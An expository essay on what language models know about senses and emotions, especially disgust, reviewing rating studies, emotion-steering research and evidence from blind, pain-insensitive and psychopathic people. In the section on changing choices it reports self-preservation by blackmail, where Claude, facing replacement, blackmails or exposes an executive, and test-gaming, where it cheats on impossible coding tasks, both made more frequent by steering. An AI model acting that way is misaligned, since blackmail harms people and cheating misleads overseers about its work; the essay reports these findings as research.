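Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones, on parts of the same two norms. The models again matched human ratings better on the Glasgow scales than on the senses. Those trained on images did no better on vision than the rest.

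They also found a problem with how researchers score models on taste and smell. Most words have nothing to do with either sense, so their ratings crowd together near zero. A rank correlation gives a lot of weight to the order of these words, even though it hardly matters whether "chair" or "Tuesday" gets 0.1 or 0.2 for taste. Correlations that give more weight to high ratings were considerably higher for taste and smell. Xu and colleagues used rank correlations, so they may have understated what models know about these senses, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because their comparisons between people had the same problem. Some models also make real errors. People gave "lemon" an average taste rating of 4.45 and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Google's Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01.

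A model can also give poor ratings even when it has most of the information it needs. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572. Before this training, its ratings for vision had a slightly negative correlation with people's (−0.08), although it can process images. Afterward, its correlations rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven Lancaster scales. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its English ratings.

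This extra training used only numerical ratings, without any images or sounds. Since it improved the ratings of words outside the training set, GPT-4o-mini must already have contained a good deal of information about what those words refer to. The training seems mainly to have taught it how to turn that information into ratings. Training on the same kind of information in question-and-answer form helped much less, and it didn't help at all for smell and interoception. Taste also remained weak, rising only from 0.36 to 0.56 even with direct training on ratings. Wu and colleagues think this is because nearly all the human ratings for taste are low, which gives a model little to learn from.

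Even plain word vectors contain some of this information. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the Lancaster ratings of 34,110 words and phrases from their vectors. With vectors from word2vec or BERT, its average squared error was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, about two-fifths lower than the 0.028 from always guessing the average rating. An error of 0.016 is equivalent to being off by about 0.6 on the original five-point scale.

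Gupta and colleagues' predictions had the lowest errors for taste and smell and the highest for vision and hearing. The researchers conclude that co-occurrence captures taste and smell well. But most words score near zero for these two senses, so a method that always predicted a low number would also make small errors. It is fairer to measure how much the vectors improve on guessing the average for each sense. The vectors did better than this guess on all eleven scales, so co-occurrence carries at least some information about every sense.

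The researchers also tested invented words such as "caeduseousness", which their network rated high for interoception. They asked 281 students which words in a set seemed most related to a given sense. The students' choices correlated with the network's ratings at 0.73 for interoception, the highest of any scale, but not significantly for smell or touch. The interoception result may reflect spelling more than sensation, since students tended to choose words containing "tion", and endings like "-tion" and "-ness" are common in English words for feelings and states.

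### Knowing a smell by its name

In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) asked harder questions about smell. Their 1,010 questions include whether a chemical has a smell, which of two chemicals is more pleasant, and whether two mixtures smell alike. The best of 21 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.4% overall.

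Each question came in two versions, one naming the chemicals and the other giving their structures in a standard notation. Models scored about 7 percentage points higher on average when given names. Makri and colleagues take this as a sign that models mostly know smells through associations between words. For example, a model that has read that butyric acid smells of vomit can answer from the name alone. The difference was small for some of the strongest models, such as 2.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Those models may reason better about chemical structure, or they may recognise the chemical from its notation and recall what people have written about it.

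All the configurations picked the more pleasant of two chemicals between 70% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so text conveys a fair amount about which smells people dislike. On questions about mixtures, which had four options, the best score was 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models tended to judge how similar mixtures were by how many chemicals they shared, but two mixtures can smell alike without sharing any. People can compare mixtures by sniffing them, but a model has to rely on written descriptions, and most combinations of chemicals have probably never been described.

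### Inner sensation

GPT-4 could judge fairly well how strongly people connect a word with sensations inside the body. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tested more specific bodily associations by showing 347 pictures to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models rated each picture for beauty, a range of emotions, and how strongly they associated it with seven parts of the body. The researchers compared these ratings with earlier answers from more than 500 people.

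The models mostly matched people on emotions, with disgust going with low beauty ratings in both, but they differed on bodily sensations. The more beautiful people found a picture, the more they reported sensations in the upper abdomen, and no other part of the body showed a significant link. Most of the models' answers lacked this link and instead associated beautiful pictures with less sensation in the hands and feet. The models were given every picture, so a lack of images does not explain the difference. Abe and colleagues suggest that people may not write enough about such sensations, or that later training may have changed how models describe them.

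### Filth, cruelty and pain

None of these studies reports a score for moral words as a group, but "filth", "cruelty" and "pain" depend on the senses in different ways. "Filth" is the easiest of the three to learn about from text. People write freely about dirt, rot and sewage and how bad they smell, and models' judgements of pleasantness suggest that they learn much of this. "Pain" depends mostly on interoception and touch. "Cruelty" has no smell or appearance of its own and is connected with the senses mainly through the victim's pain and what an onlooker feels on seeing it.

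Lancaster-style ratings test this knowledge only coarsely, because they put nausea at filth, a racing heart and a stabbing pain on a single interoception scale. A model could rate "filth" and "cruelty" correctly for interoception without distinguishing the feelings they cause. The results on beauty suggest that newer models can still make mistakes about where in the body people feel something.

Ratings of single words also tend to miss the words' moral senses. Trott and Bergen found that ratings of an ambiguous word on its own probably reflect its most common meaning, which is often the more concrete one. A rating for "dirty" therefore likely reflects mud and unwashed hands. If a model matches that rating, we learn little about whether it connects a dirty trick with disgust.

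Images could help with some of this because they show mould, flies, wounds and people covering their noses. A model trained on them might recognise filth or an injury that nobody had described. But images do not record smell, and there is only weak evidence that training on them improves what models know about smell or taste. Chemical data would be a more direct source. Makri and colleagues cite a specialised system that predicts how a substance smells from its molecular structure and describes odours about as well as people do. A language model connected to a chemical sensor and a system like that could link "vomit" to its smell without relying entirely on text.

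Cameras and chemical sensors would still not capture nausea, because it is a state of the person who smells vomit rather than a property of the vomit. A camera can record someone retching, and a sensor can identify the chemicals that caused it, but neither measures how sick the person feels. To learn that, a model would need data from inside the body or the person's own account, which is text.

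## What do models know about emotion, and what do they lack?

Nausea is only part of disgust, so a model that has never felt sick might still have something in common with a disgusted person. "The model has disgust" can mean that it knows facts about disgust, such as what causes it. It can also mean that the model has an internal state with some of the effects that disgust has in people, such as drawing their attention to a stain or putting them off a meal. Or it can mean that the model feels disgusted. Recent studies give strong evidence that models know a lot about emotions and some evidence that they have internal states that affect their choices, but none of these studies shows that a model feels anything.

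### The parts of disgust

People find rot, sores and bodily waste disgusting, as well as harmless things that have touched them. For example, someone may refuse a bowl of soup even after the waiter has removed a fly from it.

| Part of disgust | In a person | What text describes | What a text-only model has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Rot, vomit, contamination | Many examples, and how bad each one is | Knowledge of the causes, but no body for them to poison or infect |
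| Bodily side | Nausea, gagging, recoil | Phrases such as "my stomach turned" | No counterpart |
| Expression | A wrinkled nose, "yuck" | The words, and descriptions of the face | The words, but no face |
| Pull on action | Spitting out, backing away, washing | What disgusted people do | Perhaps a tendency to refuse or avoid something |
| Feeling | What being disgusted is like | People's reports of it | Unknown |

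Whether disgust drives people's moral judgements is a separate question.

### What could count as evidence

Researchers can test what a model knows about disgust with questions and ratings, or by checking whether its internal activity differs between a story about disgust and one about anger. To find a state that affects the model's behavior as disgust affects a person's, they have to change the activity and see whether the model's choices change too. It helps if the text never mentions disgust, since otherwise the model may just be responding to the mention.

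It is much harder to test whether a model feels emotion. We infer what other people feel from what they say, how they behave and the similarity of their bodies to ours. A language model has no such body, and it can imitate the many human reports of feelings it learned from. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 to answer as a famished diner watching a waiter bring a steak. It wrote, "My stomach growls in anticipation." Since Gemma has no stomach, the sentence is evidence only that it knows how hungry people talk.

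A doctor who has never been seasick can know all about seasickness. A chess program changes its play when it detects a threat to its king, but few people would conclude that it is afraid. These comparisons suggest that a model could know all about disgust, and even have a state that influences its choices as disgust would, without feeling anything, though they don't prove that models feel nothing.

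### What models know

Wu and colleagues looked for 26 emotions in Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion). They started with words that people associate with each emotion, such as "joyful" for "joy", and used sparse autoencoders to find the features that these words activated. They did this separately in English and Chinese. They could predict people's valence and arousal ratings for 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese ones from these features. A predictor trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately. Valence was easier to predict than arousal, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that models' valence ratings closely matched people's.

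In the Gemma layer that Wu and colleagues mainly used, the English set contained 8,249 features, about half of those available, so these features are hardly a separate emotional part of the model. Valence and arousal are also too coarse to identify disgust, because anger and fear are unpleasant and agitating too.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made finer distinctions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 171 emotion words. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms and asked for signs such as behaviour and physical sensations, so a story for "disgusted" might have someone gagging at an open fridge. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each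 emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion, much like the moral directions other researchers have found.

The directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking some Tylenol, said the pain was gone and asked for help getting more. The direction for "terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, than when it was 1,000. The two messages differed by only one digit and neither expressed fear, so the model must have combined the dose with what it had learned about the drug.

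Much of this knowledge seems to come from text prediction. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that emotion directions could be strengthened in all nine models it tested, including base models as small as GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Sofroniew and colleagues also found broadly similar patterns of emotional activity in Claude before and after its later training. That training made directions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active just before the model replied, and directions such as "exuberant" and "spiteful" less active. But this knowledge doesn't always appear in what models write. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models left inner states out of their descriptions of abstract words.

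### Changing the tone

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce emotional writing. They worked mainly with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and 480 descriptions of everyday events, such as a manager praising a report or sending it back. The descriptions contained no emotion words. The researchers told the model to reply to each event in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn, and calculated a direction for each emotion from its activity. They then dropped the instruction and added the direction instead:

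h ← h + 8 × RMS(h) × v

Here h is the model's activity at the last token of the user's message, v is a vector of length 1 in the emotion's direction, and RMS(h) is the typical size of the numbers in h. Multiplying by RMS(h) keeps the change in proportion to the existing activity. The researchers did this in ten of the model's 28 layers.

They also identified neurons and attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that push the activity along each direction. For each emotion, they combined about 560 of these into a "circuit" and stimulated them together. They repeated the work on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, where they doubled the strength for the circuit. The table shows how often replies to new events had the intended emotion.

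| Method | Llama, disgust | Llama, all six emotions | Qwen, disgust | Qwen, all six emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 99% | 99% | 88% | 92% |
| Adding the direction | 94% | 91% | 4% | 33% |
| Stimulating the circuit | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 66% |

The near-perfect result for Llama doesn't hold for every model. Even with the stronger setting, Qwen expressed anger in only 18% of its replies. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes it less likely to express negative emotions, though that would not explain why the circuit for disgust worked every time.

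Silencing the selected parts also gave mixed results in Qwen. Silencing two selected neurons per layer lowered the internal score for disgust by 200, compared with 0.3 for random neurons. Some of that drop was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen the neurons that contributed most to the direction they were measuring. Silencing one selected attention head per layer lowered the scores by 62 to 153, depending on the emotion, but silencing a random head per layer lowered them by 129. This is poor evidence that the selected heads are specific to emotion.

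The experiment tested only tone. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, was told to focus on tone and attitude when judging whether each reply's style matched a named emotion, and people checked its judgements. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a model steered towards disgust would refuse anything. They also derived the directions from replies written to express a requested emotion, so the directions may represent a way of speaking.

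Most other steering experiments of this kind have the same limit. Wu and colleagues had models write sentences around 400 neutral words, and a separate classifier detected more of the target emotion as they increased the steering. In a less formal test, steering towards anger made Gemma call a moving painting an insult. This changed its verdict as well as its tone, but the researchers didn't examine whether other decisions changed. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone, although steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) steered how models classified the emotion of a text while largely preserving its meaning, but it didn't test choices either.

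### Changing choices

Sofroniew and colleagues went further by asking Claude to choose between pairs of activities, drawn from a set of 64. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. They then added an emotion's direction to the model's activations while it read the descriptions of half the activities. "Blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile". The steering changed the model's stated choices, but it may only have made the activities sound more or less pleasant, without creating anything like a mood.

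The researchers also steered Claude during a test in which it plays an email assistant. The assistant learns that a new system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction, at about 5% of the usual size of the model's activity, raised this to 72%. The same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect can't be due only to whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. The figures come from an early version of the model, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

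In another test, Claude had to write code to meet requirements that no honest solution could satisfy. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" direction and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its writing, which makes it hard to dismiss the emotion directions as a matter of style. The direction might still represent urgency more than desperation, since it makes the word "urgent" more likely as well as "desperate", and urgency could also lead a model to cheat.

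The main results don't include a similar test for disgust. The closest example involves anger at a moral wrong. A user asked for features that would keep young, low-income players spending money on a game of chance. The "angry" direction was active while Claude considered the harm this would do, and less so when it refused. The researchers only observed this activity, so the example doesn't show that it contributed to the refusal. Removing the direction and repeating the request would be a better test.

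In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared internal steering with telling a model to feel an emotion. They gave a small Qwen model choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. When a prompt told the model to be afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. With fear added internally, it gambled less but its choices still depended on the payoffs, which is closer to how frightened people behave. The paper gives the example of a prompted model that avoids the gamble because the user wants it to show fear, and so is following an instruction. Internal steering changed choices less reliably than prompting, however, and for many tasks both methods had largely superficial effects unless the model reasoned before answering.

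*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that emotion affects models' wording and their behaviour, including reasoning, safety and tasks with several steps. A stronger emotion did not always have a larger effect. Similarly, in the blackmail test, moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger made Claude expose the affair to the whole company.

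Words in a prompt can also change a model's judgements, without anyone directly altering its internal activity. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions such as disgust or pride to first-person accounts of everyday behaviour. Positive emotions generally made models rate the behaviour as more acceptable and negative ones less, with shifts of up to about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. People's ratings didn't shift systematically. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), irrelevant negative material made models more likely to choose actions that broke moral rules. Neither result shows that the model was in an emotional state. In Saim and Jiang's study, a model could treat the narrator's emotion as information about the narrator's character. That may be why remorse, a negative emotion, led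 to higher acceptability ratings.

### Whose emotion, and for how long?

A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the emotion directions in Claude mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe for a more lasting state. The probe worked on their own dialogues, including some in which a character hid an emotion, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content. The model may not need a lasting state, because it can look back at the earlier conversation whenever an emotion becomes relevant again.

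The model uses the same directions to represent the emotions of the user, characters in stories and the assistant it plays. If "disgusted" is active, it could be because a character in a novel is disgusted. Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The comparison explains how an emotion can affect behaviour without the performer feeling it, though human actors sometimes do feel the emotions they play.

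### What theories of emotion imply

Whether any of this amounts to emotion depends partly on what an emotion is. On bodily-feeling theories, an emotion is the experience of changes in one's body. In the classic version, from 1884, the psychologist William James argued that we feel afraid because we tremble, rather than the reverse. Disgust at vomit would then be largely the feeling of one's stomach turning and one's body pulling back. A language model has no body, so on this view it can't feel disgust, however well its internal activity matches disgust's effects.

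Appraisal theories of emotion start from a judgement about how something affects one's goals or wellbeing. Disgust, for example, involves judging that something would contaminate or degrade. Claude's response to the dangerous dose looks much like an appraisal, since it depended on what the dose meant. But the dose threatened the user, not Claude, and it is unclear whether anything matters to Claude the way a person's health matters to them. Claude's preferences between activities might count as goals of a sort. Many appraisal theorists also regard bodily changes as a normal part of emotion, so they might not count a judgement alone as an emotion.

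Constructed-emotion theories, associated with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, hold that the brain uses learned concepts to interpret bodily sensations. It might interpret a churning stomach as disgust near a blocked drain, or as anxiety before an exam. Many of these concepts come from language and culture, and a model can learn those from text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) draws on Barrett to distinguish emotion from affect, the basic feelings of pleasantness and agitation. It suggests that researchers might link language models to affect, much as they have linked them to vision. Without such a link, a model has the concept of disgust but no bodily sensations to apply it to.

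### Does emotion need a body?

The argument that emotion requires a body rests on what emotions do as well as how they feel. Animals have to keep themselves fed, uninjured and free of infection, and emotions help them do it. Disgust, for example, keeps people from eating spoiled food and from getting close to someone else's vomit. A language model can describe food poisoning, but it can't get sick and has nothing comparable to a body to protect.

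A good reply is that this argument requires something to protect, which needn't be a living body. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that battery depletion, sensor damage or a loss of control could play a similar part in an artificial agent. These would have to be built into how the agent controls itself, not just described to it in text. A robot whose sensors clog easily might learn to notice dirt early, avoid it and clean itself after contact, even when this delayed its work. That would be much closer to the way disgust motivates people than a chatbot writing that something is disgusting.

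The best answer to this is that such a robot could have a state that functions in some ways like disgust, but the state need not feel like anything. A phone dims its screen when its battery runs low, and few people think it feels tired. A more complicated system of the same kind might feel something, but its success at protecting itself wouldn't be a reason to think so. Supporters of the reply can fairly say that nobody has explained why regulating a stomach should produce feeling either.

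The reply also doesn't help the language models in these studies much. Among Sofroniew and colleagues' examples, Claude came closest to having a stake of its own in a coding session. Its "desperate" direction became more active as it noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Running out of tokens would have stopped the work without harming the model.

Better data about bodies wouldn't by itself change this. Abe and colleagues point out that methods for measuring inner sensations are fairly new, but recordings from many nauseous people might eventually teach a model things about nausea that nobody has put into words. The model would still have no body of its own to regulate.

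## Do people who lack a sense or a feeling have the concept?

Text-only language models lack every sense and every bodily feeling, so they can't show how much any single one contributes to a concept. Some people lack only one, such as people blind from birth, who have never seen yellow, and the few people who have never felt physical pain. If they understand "yellow" and "pain" much as everyone else does, they must have learned the words some other way, most likely through talk. Researchers treat these cases as natural experiments because it would be unethical to take the experience away on purpose. But the groups are small, and their members often differ from other people in more than the missing experience.

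People who lack a sense or a feeling usually know much more about what they have missed than one might expect. They tend to have trouble with details that are hard to infer, and with recognising an instance that nobody has described.

### What blind people know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow, but might take "yellow" to mean a texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) cites evidence against him. A blind four-year-old called Kelli knew that colours belong to physical things and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Blind adults also know that red is more like orange than like blue.

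To see how detailed such knowledge is, the researchers compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. In one task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers calculated what share of each group had put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated these shares between groups.

| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
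|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average agreement of a sighted person with the sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average agreement of a blind person with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| How easily sighted people put it into words | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Squaring the figures in the first row shows that the two groups shared 66% of the variation for shape, 59% for texture and only 12% for colour. Sighted people sorted the animals into white, pink, grey and black-and-white piles, but blind people did not.

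Even on shape and size, blind and sighted people differed in the details. Both groups judged elephants larger than bears, but only sighted people consistently judged bears larger than cows. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Blind people seem to have worked out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. That method fails for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

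The last row of the table shows how briefly and consistently sighted people described their piles. It is the researchers' main reason for doubting that blind people learn appearance by remembering descriptions. Colour was the easiest to describe, so if blind people relied on descriptions, they should have known more about colour than about any other feature, but they knew the least about it.

But people don't always mention facts that are easy to put into words. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour that speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one. They said "white elephant" more often than "gray elephant", presumably because listeners already know that elephants are grey.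 Only a quarter of the colour descriptions gave the typical colour. Blind people may therefore learn animal colours from descriptions after all, and may be misled by them.

### Could word statistics supply the same knowledge?

If blind people learn about appearance from language, a program that has only language might learn it too. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, tested this with word vectors like those of skip-gram. They measured how close the vectors for different animals were to each other, and whether a word like "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The distances correlated significantly with how blind and sighted people sorted animals by shape, texture and colour, although the vectors carried much less information about colour than about shape. The distances also reflected which animals are biologically related.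 Blind people could therefore have learned that ostriches are birds from the same statistics, which weakens the case for inference as an alternative to learning from word statistics.

In earlier research, blind and sighted people's judgements of the meanings of verbs such as "twinkle" and "flare" correlated at 0.90. The vectors correlated with sighted people's judgements at 0.59 and with blind people's at 0.63.

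Kim, Elli and Bedny replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019) that they had never meant to reject language as a source. They claimed that blind people mostly use language to learn about kinds of animal, and infer the rest. They noted that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either agreed with the vectors, and that the vectors led to errors no person makes, such as that goldfish have feathers. So in 2019 simple word statistics contained only some of the knowledge that blind people have.

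A later study, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025), used a much stronger model, a text-only version of GPT-4. The researchers asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. Bright colours serve a purpose on half of the objects, such as a fairy-tale book. The others had the same shape, but bright colours serve no purpose on them, as with an instruction manual. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for the first kind. An average blind participant's answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for an average sighted participant. GPT-4's correlation with individuals in both groups averaged 0.50.

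The researchers also looked at the *difference* in colours within each pair of objects. On this measure GPT-4 correlated with blind people at 0.60, but with sighted people at only 0.23, which was not statistically significant. We would expect this if GPT-4 and blind people had both learned about colour from language, but with only 30 pairs the result is tentative. The explanations are less informative, since GPT-4 described experience it did not have. Asked about instruction manuals, it referred to "most I've seen".

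A model can do better than blind people on plain facts about colour. Hauptman and colleagues report that in earlier work all the sighted participants called bananas yellow but only half the blind ones did, whereas GPT-4 correctly gives "pink" as the colour of axolotls, a kind of salamander. We therefore can't treat blind people's knowledge as the limit of what text can teach.

Some parts of a moral concept may be easier to infer than others, just as a blind person can infer an animal's shape more easily than its colour. Someone who knows that prejudice is a kind of unfairness can infer that its victims have a grievance, much as a blind person infers that an ostrich has feathers. How a particular insult feels may be more like an animal's colour, because it doesn't follow from the general category and people who know it may not mention it.

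### Judging pain without having felt it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can burn a hand or break a bone without feeling pain. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared how these patients and people without the condition judge someone else's pain. The two groups' ratings did not differ when painful situations were described in words. The patients were also about as likely to see pain in a face.

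The difference appeared when the patients watched film clips of people getting hurt. The researchers had kept any visible or audible sign of suffering out of these clips. The patients rated them lower on average than other people did, varied more in their ratings, and reacted with less aversion.

Rating the described injuries probably depends mostly on knowing what people say about pain, while rating the filmed ones depends on recognising a painful injury when it happens. Someone who has never felt pain will have heard many times that shutting a finger in a car door is agony, and can rate a description of it from memory. With a silent film of an injury, they have to judge from the event itself how much it hurts.

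The patients' lack of pain did not show in their ratings of descriptions, so a text-only model's good ratings of words for touch or interoception can't show that nothing is missing either. Such a model can't take the film task, because someone would first have to put the clip into words.

The film results don't show that the patients failed to grasp what pain is. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings to both faces and films, a link the researchers did not find in the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues suggested that patients use empathy to estimate pain they can't relate to their own experience. They can presumably remember being frightened or miserable, which would help them see why an injured person is distressed.

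Brain imaging gives some support to this idea. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports that in a 2009 study by Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron, seeing someone in pain activated two regions involved in emotion in both patients and other people. A British Psychological Society summary adds that patients' empathy scores correlated with activity in regions that people use to take another person's perspective. The comparison group showed no such correlation. Activity in these regions is only indirect evidence, since they respond to much besides pain.

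The more recent review *Pain suffering and the self* reports that pain-insensitive patients become distressed when they see pictures of injuries, and suggests that thinking about other people's experiences could be enough to cause this distress. If so, knowledge can produce some of the feeling in people who have never had the sensation, but these people already have emotions that the knowledge can trigger.

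### Do psychopathic offenders know what is wrong?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion and a lack of empathy and remorse. It is a more direct test for moral concepts than blindness, because people with the disorder hear the same moral talk as everyone else but seem to feel less of the emotion that usually accompanies it.

The best-known test is whether people can distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting another child is wrong whatever the teacher says. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three can make this distinction. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders in secure hospitals, and the psychopathic offenders had trouble telling the two kinds of rule apart. Blair's explanation is that they lack empathy for victims,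 and so don't see that a victim's suffering is a reason not to hit someone even if an authority allows it.

If that explanation were right, we would expect psychopathic offenders to treat hitting like talking in class, as something a teacher could permit. Instead, they tended to say that breaking *any* of the rules would be wrong no matter who allowed it. They could have been confused about morality, or they could equally have wanted to look reformed, an obvious motive for someone locked in a secure hospital.

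In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, using a forced choice in which the prisoners could no longer make a good impression by calling everything morally wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners separated moral from conventional wrongs, but intelligence and some individual psychopathic traits did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

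This result is more credible because the study was larger and its method was better. But a person can sort wrongs correctly by knowing what other people condemn, without condemning any of it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that tried to separate this knowledge from personal judgment. The researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The answers suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

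Other studies distinguish judging an act from choosing it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said whether it was acceptable to harm someone for a greater benefit, and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits, especially a lack of feeling, were more willing to do it but no more likely to call it acceptable. A student with a high score is not a psychopath, and all the choices were hypothetical. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of criminal offenders, total psychopathy scores had no meaningful relation to moral decisions, although separate parts of the disorder did.

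These results make it plausible that someone can know fairly well which acts are wrong while caring less than usual about avoiding them. They don't show that anyone can learn this with no moral feeling, since psychopathy is a matter of degree and people with high scores still have some emotions.

### Early and late brain damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, helps people connect situations with emotional responses. Damage to it in infancy can affect how moral concepts develop, whereas people injured as adults already have those concepts. Comparing the two groups may show whether feeling matters for learning moral concepts, for using them later, or for both.

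Adults with such damage usually answer moral dilemmas normally, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of patient studies. Their answers differ when the dilemma involves seriously injuring someone with one's own hands, often to save several others. They accept the injury more often than other people do, decide faster, and show a weaker skin response, a sign of less emotional arousal. They also tend to judge actions by their results and neglect intentions. For example, such a patient might see little wrong with a landlord who tried but failed to evict a tenant over an accent.

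Early damage seems to do more harm. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two patients, studied by Anderson and colleagues, who suffered the damage in early childhood. At 20 and 23 they lacked empathy and behaved amorally, although their general intellectual abilities were normal. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral and social questions, though they had presumably heard plenty of moral talk growing up.

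One interpretation is that people need emotion to acquire moral concepts but can keep most of them without it. The patients injured as adults would then be like the nurse who no longer minds vomit but still knows what disgust is. A text-only model would be more like the patients injured as children, because it has never had the feelings.

The early cases have other explanations. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that distant parts of the brain need normal connections with this region to develop, so an early injury may disrupt much more than emotion. It also suggests that people injured later can draw on experience from before the injury, which is closer to the first interpretation. The evidence comes from very few patients. They also resemble models less than they seem to, because they had trouble learning from punishment, whereas developers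 can change a model's behaviour by penalising bad answers.

### Does feeling disgusted make people judge more harshly?

Experiments on disgust induce the feeling instead of studying people who lack it. If disgust contributes to moral judgement while people are judging, those who feel disgusted should judge wrongdoing more harshly, even when their disgust has an unrelated cause. *Effects of Core Disgust and Moral Disgust on Moral Judgment* calls this the amplification hypothesis and cites several studies in its favour.

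In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The ice water produced the harshest judgements, especially of moderately serious offences. General discomfort may therefore explain results that others have attributed to disgust.

In a second experiment, people with a hand in the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences, while those with a hand in ice water did the opposite. This fits the idea that purity is the moral foundation closest to disgust, but *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* notes that researchers still disagree about whether the connection is special.

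In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments. On average, disgust made moral judgements harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11). When they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, the effect disappeared (d = −0.01). *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, a later paper, cites further doubts about whether the effect is real or specific to disgust.

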